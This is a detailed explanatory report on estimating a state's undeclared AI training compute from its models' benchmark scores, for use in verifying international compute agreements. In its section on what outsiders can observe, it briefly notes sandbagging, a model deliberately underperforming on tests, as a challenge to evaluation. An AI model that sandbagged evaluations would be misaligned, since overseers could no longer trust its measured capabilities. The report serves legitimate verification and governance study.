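# Inferring undeclared AI training from a state's observed model capabilities

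## What is a verifier trying to infer from a model's capabilities?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation. Governments have begun to impose legal duties based on that amount, and researchers have drafted international agreements under which states would declare it or keep it below a ceiling. Such agreements need a way for a verifier, either another state or a body acting for several, to check that a state is complying. Most proposals check the inputs to training, such as chips, buildings and electricity, but the capabilities of the resulting model are another possible source of evidence. If a state declares a small training run and then releases a model as good as ones that took other developers ten times the computation, rival governments will want to know how. The verifier has to estimate from the model's capabilities how much computation went into it, and then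 decide whether that estimate is consistent with the declaration.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, a computer has the model predict the next token in a passage, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication.

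Two quantities nearly settle that total, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain. When a token passes forward through a model with N parameters, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. Working out the corrections means going back through the model, and that costs about twice as much, 4N, because the computer has to trace the error both to the parameters of each layer and to the signals that entered it. The sum is 6N per token. For D tokens:

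training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a hypothetical 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

N includes only the parameters that are active for a given token, since many models have a "mixture of experts" design that sends each token through only part of the network. The rule also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text, but omitting it makes little difference at ordinary lengths. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

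A verifier can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed they achieve, typically 20 to 60 percent for language models. An Nvidia H100, which policy documents tend to use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that, the invented run would take 1,000 H100s just under three months. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. A foreign verifier often has the inputs for neither method, and an estimate from test scores is much rougher.

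### Why rules count compute

Governments worry about what AI models can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it exists. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and outsiders such as cloud providers can partly check the figure. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold catches the best-funded developers and spares the rest. Compute also tracks capability on average. Researchers have measured "scaling laws" showing that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows.

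The compute thresholds in current and proposed laws differ by several orders of magnitude. The EU AI Act, as quoted by Erben and colleagues in 2025, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

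Unlike these laws, which require paperwork and precautions from companies, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose prohibitions on states. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require advance reporting, approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, and is aimed mainly at models that predate the agreement. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

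Fixed compute thresholds become outdated because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that this compute falls threefold a year, and their draft restricts algorithmic research for that reason. Lawmakers also know about the problem. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that a state department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

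If the training cap is as low as 10^24 FLOP, a strong model alone does not prove that a state broke the rules. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded this cap by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A state could lawfully download one, add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, and have a model stronger than any it could lawfully have trained from scratch. The verifier therefore also needs to know which model the state started from.

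### Four kinds of undeclared training

"Undeclared training" can mean at least four things, and a model's abilities bear on them very unequally.

A state may carry out a secret run, which appears in no declaration, or declare a run but understate its size. Erben and colleagues separate these because different checks catch them. An inspector can compare the declared size of an understated run with other figures, but to catch a secret run, the inspector has to find a developer or data center that nobody reported.

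A state may also leave out research compute, which includes experiments, failed runs and the production of synthetic training data. Whether this breaks a rule depends on the wording. The draft treaty applies its thresholds to each run separately, so a hundred separate experiments of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would need no report, although together they come to half the cap. A large-scale search over training settings, however, counts as a run. EU law is also unclear about synthetic data. Generating it updates no parameters, so the counting rule of Erben and colleagues suggests leaving that compute out, but a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities.

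Finally, a state may train on forbidden hardware. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Training in a hidden cluster would be a violation even if the run were small enough to be legal.

Capabilities bear most directly on an understated run, because the verifier can compare the model with the declared compute figure. A secret run offers no such comparison until a model or its work surfaces. If the state then attributes the model to a modest declared run, the case becomes one of understatement. Unreported research compute shows up only indirectly, as a better training recipe. The final run may be exactly as large as the state said and still produce a model that is unusually good for its size, which from outside looks the same as having clever researchers. Capability scores reveal almost nothing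 about undeclared hardware, since a FLOP does the same work on a smuggled chip as on a legal one. They would matter only if the model seemed to need more compute than all the declared chips could have supplied.

### What an outsider gets to see

How much a verifier can infer depends on how the capability comes to light. If the model is available only through an interface, such as a chat page or a paid API, the verifier can put thousands of test questions to it but can't count its parameters, tell how much computation goes into each answer, or be sure that a single model is answering.

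Published weights are much better evidence. The verifier can run the model on its own machines, control how much computation it uses per answer, and get N, the number of parameters, from the files. To estimate training compute with the 6 × N × D rule, the verifier must still rely on the developer's claim about D, the number of training tokens. Leaked weights permit the same tests, but their origin is less certain. The file may be an unfinished version, and the state can deny that the model is its own.

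Sometimes the verifier has only a result, such as a scientific discovery or a cyberattack that seems beyond the abilities of any known model. Nobody can rerun it under controlled conditions, and the verifier doesn't know how many attempts failed first or how much of the work people did. A single result therefore supports only a loose guess about the model behind it, and an even looser one about how that model was trained.

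In all of these cases, the state partly controls what others see. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation.

### Comparing two explanations

A high score doesn't translate directly into a verdict. What the verifier can ask is how likely this capability would be if the declaration were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, combines the two:

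odds of a false declaration after the evidence = odds before × P(capability, if false) / P(capability, if true)

Suppose a state declares 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the treaty's cap, for a training run that actually used 3 × 10^24. (All the numbers here are invented.) Before testing the model, the verifier puts the probability of this kind of cheating at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The model then scores very well. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would produce such a score 60 percent of the time, and an honest run of the declared size would do so 20 percent of the time. The score is therefore three times as likely if the state cheated, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. If an honest run would reach that score only 2 percent of the time, the score would be 30 times as likely if the state cheated, and the probability would rise to about 77 percent.

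So the inference depends almost entirely on the probability of the score given an honest declaration, which is the hardest number to estimate. It has to account for every innocent explanation for a good result: a better algorithm, training on the outputs of a stronger foreign model, heavy computation when answering, or practice on questions similar to the test's. A verifier who underestimates any of these will infer cheating where there is none.

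Capability evidence can, at best, expose only large overruns. Training runs of 1.1 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP both break the cap, but the smaller one yields a model barely distinguishable from a legal one. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a mismatch of more than tenfold between a developer's own hardware-based and parameter-based figures as evidence of non-compliance. Those two methods normally agree within a factor of two, so an estimate based on a model's scores would presumably need an even wider margin.

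An unimpressive public model is also weaker evidence than an impressive one. A state that hides its best work is about as likely to release an unimpressive model as a state that has nothing to hide, so the ratio is close to 1 and the verifier learns almost nothing.

### The place of capabilities in published verification schemes

The main studies of how to verify AI agreements make almost no use of inference from a model's capabilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, on-site inspections and chips that report their own location. None of the ten relies on how well a model performs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks: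 security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It adds weaker supplements such as satellite images and "open-source information", which is the category where a public model's test scores would fit most naturally.

These schemes do use model tests, but for other purposes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want states to be able to authenticate each other's evaluations, for example to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. To rule out a large training run, they would locate the chips, set aside facilities too small to matter, and check how the chips in the others are being used. Under the 2025 draft treaty, the technical body would test declared models to learn what a given amount of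 compute can now achieve, and adjust the thresholds accordingly. A verifier here must instead infer compute from capability, but those tests would also produce the reference data it needs to judge what an honest run of a given size can do.

Only the Joint Research Centre study explicitly proposes the inference, in a single paragraph. Scaling laws link compute to prediction error, which helps to predict benchmark scores, so Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could estimate compute from scores without asking for trade secrets. They say this could work "in theory" for both understated and undeclared runs, and give the example of spot-checking models that supposedly fall well below the threshold.

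There are decent reasons for the neglect. Wasil and colleagues want warning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage, but a capability becomes visible only after training is over. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithmic progress may be rapid, in which case better algorithms could explain a surprising score without any undeclared training. They also judge unilateral verification to be "of limited use" for rules about computations, because states cannot reliably see what others run on their chips. They favor cooperative checks on hardware instead.

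Capability evidence can still help when cooperation fails. Wasil and colleagues list evasions such as burying a data center and buying chips through a shell company, but neither changes a model's test scores. A verifier can also test a public model without anyone's permission. By contrast, under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection of a suspected site requires consensus in an Executive Council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

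## How is a benchmark score turned into an estimate of training compute?

To judge how likely a capability would be under an honest declaration, a verifier has to know how capable models of a given size usually are and how much they vary. Published data roughly show both, and researchers have also done the reverse calculation, estimating compute from capability. In early 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere. Its database had no compute figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nine other important models, so it estimated them from the models' benchmark scores. It left these estimates out of the main database because they were more speculative than most of its others.

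### From many scores to one number

The crudest method uses a single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* plots scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against compute. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Below that, most models score little better than random guessing, so the test can't be used to distinguish a run of 10^22 FLOP from one of 10^23. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the scores are much more scattered. Benchmarks are also useful only for a short time, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly.

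Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by stitching many benchmarks together. They assume that every model has one capability number, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

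With one benchmark, the formula can be solved for capability: C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. For example, a model that scores 77 percent on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4 has a capability of about 2.3. With many benchmarks, a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, they can be compared through other models that were tested on both. The units are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

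The S-curve also makes nearly perfect scores useless for estimating training compute. On the invented benchmark, going from 50 to 51 percent raises C by 0.01, but going from 98 to 99 percent raises it by 0.18. Under Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability relates to compute, an increase of 0.18 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in training compute, yet a handful of badly worded questions could account for the one-point change in score.

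Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale therefore equals about 24 index points. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models and corrects for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions. It uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so a high score may partly reflect heavy computation during answering.

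Even this averaged number has a margin of error. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3 at 133, with a 90 percent interval from 128.6 to 135.6. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, that seven-point range corresponds to a nearly sixfold difference in compute, so the verifier has a sizeable error even before considering how the model was made. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that these intervals describe a model's position relative to the two anchor models, which have no uncertainty by construction.

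A single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images. For inferring compute, though, a single number may be the right choice. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke benchmark results into statistical components. Three of these captured about 95 percent of the variance, but only the largest rose clearly with training compute. The drawback for a verifier is that, as Epoch AI warns, highly specialized models may score low on a general index despite being very capable in their own field. A state could therefore use a great deal of compute to train a model for cyberattacks without the model scoring high on the index.

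### From capability to compute

Ho and colleagues then relate capability to training compute, F, with a straight line:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. With the average k of 0.168, ten times the compute raises capability by 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

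Estimating k is hard because developers increased their compute and improved their training methods over the same years. A line fitted to all the models attributes the gains from both to compute, and yields k = 0.22. Ho and colleagues instead looked within families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Scores are most predictable within such families, and *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute. Only three families, all Meta's, had enough data, with four models each. The estimates of k were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it. They left out distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the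 compute of the final run doesn't account for what such models can do. Including them adds one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with k = 0.15.

To get compute from capability, the verifier solves the equation for F. The most convenient form for checking a declaration is

implied compute = declared compute × e^(r / k)

where r is the residual, the distance between the model's capability and the line at its declared compute.

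Suppose a state declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its model scores 0.30 units above the line. At k = 0.168 the exponent is 0.30 / 0.168 ≈ 1.79, and e^1.79 is about 6. The model performs as if it had used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Because k sits in the exponent, small disagreements about it make a large difference:

| Source of k | k | Implied ÷ declared | Implied compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 12 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
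| Qwen 2.5 family | 0.15 | 7.4 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Average of the three Meta families | 0.168 | 6.0 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 4.5 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 3.9 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The result also depends on b, which the verifier has to estimate from other developers' models of about the same date. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. A verifier using a line that is one year out of date would therefore find an excess as large as the one in this example even if the state had declared all its training.

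The value of k may not be constant. Ho and colleagues say that progress might change k, and that they lack the data to test whether the relationship differs by scale. The index values for the Llama 3.1 family hint that it does. Meta trained the three sizes on roughly the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their parameters. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the index rises from 115 to 125, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. From 70 to 405 billion, it rises by only 3.5 points, or less than 5 points per tenfold increase. This evidence is weak because the 8-billion model's interval is 17 points wide. If the pattern is real, though, an excess of 0.30 units (about 7 index points) would suggest a four- or fivefold overrun for a small model and about a 35-fold overrun for a large one.

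Differences in how models are trained can make the estimate wrong even when the reference model is from the right date. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training compute, according to Ho and colleagues, yet it scored 0.14 units higher. An estimate based on Grok 4 would have put GPT-5's training compute at more than eleven times the actual amount.

### How far honest models stray from the line

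GPT-5 is one case, and a verifier needs to know how common such cases are. The best evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated each one's training compute with the 6 × N × D rule, and recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

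ln(score / (1 − score)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ F + period effect + developer effect + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. The period effect captures improvements in methods that were shared by everyone, and the developer effect captures whatever a company consistently does better than others. The residual, ε, is what remains. Dividing ε by β converts it into compute, so a model with residual ε performs as if it had used 10^(ε/β) times its real compute. The researchers estimated β at 0.79, so a model with a residual of 0.5 performs as if it had used 4.3 times its real compute.

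Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores, while the residual accounted for 47 percent. For the 122 models from major developers, the shares were 45 and 36 percent. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. A verifier doesn't know where in that range a state laboratory with no track record belongs.

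The residuals are most useful to a verifier because they measure how much models vary even when the date and developer are known. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, it was 186 times as efficient.

Mertens and colleagues do not convert this spread into a false-alarm rate, but it can be converted if these developers' compute figures are correct and the spread is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart. Since log₁₀ 41 = 1.61, one standard deviation is 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63, or a factor of 4.3 in compute. An apparent tenfold excess is then 1.59 standard deviations above average, and 5.6 percent of models with correctly declared compute would exceed it.

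At that tenfold threshold, a verifier testing 100 honest models would wrongly flag five or six. The tenfold margin that Erben and colleagues suggested for a developer's own figures is therefore too narrow for test scores. For a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the verifier would have to set the threshold at 3.09 standard deviations, an apparent excess of about 90-fold. On hard mathematics, a tenfold threshold would wrongly flag one honest model in eight, and the one-in-1,000 threshold would be around 550-fold.

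A stricter threshold misses more violators. Suppose a state used ten times its declared compute, and its recipe was average for its date and developer, give or take the same spread. Its model would exceed the 90-fold threshold only about once in 15 attempts. Even if the state used a hundred times its declared compute, its model would exceed the threshold only slightly more than half the time.

Bayes' rule makes better use of the same numbers than a fixed threshold does. An apparent excess of exactly tenfold is about 3.5 times as likely from a tenfold violator as from an honest state. A verifier that previously put the probability of such cheating at 10 percent should therefore raise it to about 28 percent. That might justify asking questions, but the state was still probably honest.

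These figures could be too pessimistic. MMLU-Pro is a single test, and an index built from dozens should be less noisy. Some of the scatter also comes from errors in the compute data. In a version of their analysis that excludes the most speculative compute estimates, Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about twenty times the usual figure of 3 × 10^24. They probably counted all of its 671 billion parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. Mistakes like this make models look more or less efficient than they are, and a verifier with better records would see a narrower spread.

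The bell-curve assumption could instead make the 90-fold threshold too low. A sample of 122 models from major developers is too small to show what happens once in 1,000 cases, and a few exceptionally good recipes would raise the threshold. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether the residuals in their own capability data follow a bell curve, and three of the four rejected it.

### Does the error shrink at the frontier?

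Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They took the best model from the first period of their data, Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, GPT-4.5, and split each model's predicted log-odds into parts due to compute, period, developer and residual. The part due to compute was 77 percent for the first and 88 percent for the second. These percentages measure how much compute contributes to a frontier model's performance, but they don't measure how accurately anyone could estimate compute from the scores of such models, which are the ones a verifier cares most about.

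GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, by the study's estimates. A verifier who started from their scores, 84.6 and 30.2 percent, and subtracted the period and developer effects would have inferred an increase of only about 100-fold. That is too low by a factor of 50, which is larger than the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in the whole group. Part of the problem may be the compute figure for GPT-4.5, an outside guess that the researchers call highly uncertain. If the guess is right, the case shows that a huge training run can go unnoticed when the resulting model performs worse than expected for its size.

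The regressions are also evidence that inferring compute from scores probably gets less reliable towards the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the residual accounted for 39 percent of the variation among the larger models and 32 percent among the smaller ones. The slope β was also flatter for the larger models, at 0.47 instead of 1.10, which fits the pattern in the Llama 3.1 index values. With a flatter slope, the same error in score produces a larger error in estimated compute. A model that scores 0.5 above expectation would appear to have used about three times its real compute at the steeper slope and twelve times at the flatter one.

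All of these numbers also predate the shift to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute used in reasoning. With those models included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale. Reasoning models have led since September 2024, and the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

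The old line fails for them. GPT-4.5 has an index value of about 138, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has one of 162. If k = 0.168 still held and training recipes had not changed, Fable 5 would have needed about 500 times the training compute of GPT-4.5. Given the study's figure for GPT-4.5, that is 2 × 10^30 FLOP, which would take a million H100s more than 150 years.

A verifier in late 2026 would want a new fit based on reasoning models, but there is little data for one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures are limited for closed models, particularly recent ones. States that declared their compute truthfully under an agreement would help fill this gap, but the verifier would have to be fairly sure which declarations were true before using them to judge the rest.

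### Fitting a ceiling instead of an average

A later fit by Zhang and colleagues suits a verifier better in some ways. It estimates what the best 2 percent of models achieve with a given amount of compute, rather than what a typical model achieves. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, covering open-weight models up to March 2026, and fitted an S-shaped curve through the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute.

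The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training at 10^24 FLOP. For a base model trained with that much compute, the curve gives 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, 42 percent on GPQA and 54 percent on MATH Level 5, scores that only one model in fifty should exceed. The curve can also be read backwards, from a score to roughly the least compute with which a very good training recipe has so far reached it. If that minimum is far above the compute the state declared, the state can't explain the score just by saying that its engineers were better than average. The verifier would have to run the tests the way Zhang and colleagues did, because scores depend heavily on the prompt and set-up.

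They also checked whether the ceiling holds over time, which matters because a verifier has to judge new models by data from older ones. They fitted the curve to one period's models and counted how many from the next period fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That is good for forecasting but less reassuring as a basis for accusations, because an error of two points can double the share of honestly declared models above the line from 2 to 4 percent. Across all six benchmarks, the curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a ceiling that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped less than one might expect. Many of the models are variants of the same base model, so "one in fifty" describes fine-tuned versions, not independent training efforts.

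Mathematics was the exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent on MATH Level 5 at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. A verifier relying on the early ceiling would have suspected undeclared training behind nearly every good small model that followed. On MMLU-Pro, models of that size rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept their lead. Some of that smaller rise presumably reflects extra compute, since developers now train small models on far more text. Before any post-training, models also came close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but were well below it on mathematics. Broad knowledge tests are therefore safer than mathematics tests for inferring training compute, because post-training can change mathematics scores so much.

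## What besides training compute can raise a score?

A model may score higher because it spent longer on each answer, because its developer added an effective stage of training that used little compute, or because it was trained on questions much like the ones in the test. By changing the test, a verifier can trace some of the wide variation in scores among honestly declared models to these causes.

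### Longer thinking

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps as tokens, so ten times as many tokens means roughly ten times the inference-time compute, with no change to the weights. Developers usually let the user choose an effort level. The table shows how that choice affects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. The index scores and token counts come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*. The other scores are for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

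| Effort | Output tokens on the index (millions) | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's own context tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 45 | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 10.3 | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 18.2 | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 25.6 | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 32.3 | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 54.3 | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 14 index points higher at max effort than at low effort, but wrote five times as many tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the same index, eight points more than Astra at max effort, but it wrote about five times as many tokens as Astra did at that setting (275 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The two scores alone therefore don't show how much of Fable's lead comes from training.

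A verifier has to match the number of tokens, because matching the effort labels would not make the comparison fair. Astra wrote more with reasoning switched off than at low effort, and scored higher. Developers also build the settings differently. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 cuts reasoning off at a limit, while Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for attempts that exceed a token budget. When *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort, the model used only 12 percent more tokens and did no better.

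Two estimates suggest that generating ten to twenty times as many tokens can raise a score as much as using three to ten times the training compute. The tenfold figure comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300, or one fourteenth as many. But the models that generate the most tokens probably also have the best reasoning training, so some of the gains attributed to the extra tokens may have come from that training.

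Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* comes closer to isolating the effect of thinking, because it compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 with thinking was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. Thinking made the output 10 to 20 times longer and accounted for about half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to about three times the training compute. A verifier who allows the suspect model many more output tokens than the models it is compared with will overestimate its training compute by a similar factor, and one who allows it far fewer will underestimate it.

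Longer thinking can't raise a score indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the gains from it flatten in every period of the data. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model, which had nine times the training compute, scored higher at every token budget. So if a state says it let a small model think for longer, a verifier who has the model's weights can check whether its score levels off below the score that raised suspicion.

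The effect also depends heavily on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 points on average, although models differed widely and the sample had only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, rose about as much between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, rose 0.3 points with a budget more than 600 times as large. If a model scores far higher than expected on FrontierMath but about as expected on HealthBench, a large token budget is one likely reason.

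Newer models also kept improving at budgets where older ones had levelled off. A verifier should therefore run the suspect model and the reference models over the same wide range of budgets and compare the curves. Published scores are a poor substitute because only 13 percent of the documents examined for *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reported the budget.

The software around the model also has to match for scores to be comparable. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's context tools preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these tools, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort level and used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games it solved with both set-ups. The change of software raised the score while reducing inference-time compute. Telling models whether their answers are right also raises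 scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points with this information and 9 points without it.

A verifier needs the model's weights to control all of these conditions, because a service behind an API could make several attempts and return only the best one. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget of a deployed model, backed by signed specifications and audit logs. That would help, but the verifier would then have a second declaration to check.

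### Training after the main run

Post-training can raise scores far more than its share of training compute would suggest. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI give this as the first of three objections to treating training compute as a proxy for capability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and each update makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, was probably GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more training compute. At high effort, o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and 95 percent on hard competition mathematics, compared with 48 and 50 percent for GPT-4o.

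Suppose a state uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP for a model's main training run and adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. If the model gains as much as the early reasoning models did, it will perform like a non-reasoning model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a verifier who compares it with non-reasoning models will wrongly infer that the state used eight times the cap. Using reasoning models as the reference would remove most of this error, but developers differ in how much reinforcement learning they do and how well they do it. Epoch AI's estimates of the gain range from none to a hundredfold, with a central value of tenfold.

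The second objection is that a declaration can leave out several large uses of compute, because regulators usually count only the main training run and post-training. One is synthetic data, text that a model writes for another model to learn from. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which the authors call an extreme case. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the text, so this was also a form of distillation. The authors read the EU AI Act as counting synthetic data, although its wording is ambiguous, and note that the Biden administration's executive order, no longer in force, did not. Another use is the reward model, a separate model that grades answers during reinforcement learning. Building one can require millions of sample answers, and the authors find that existing rules count none of that compute.

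Developers can count the compute used for reinforcement learning in more than one way. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on one takes 6N. A developer that discards three of every four attempts therefore uses 8N FLOP on generation for every 6N on training. A declaration that covers only the training updates would omit more than half of that stage's compute, even without counting the compute used to grade the attempts.

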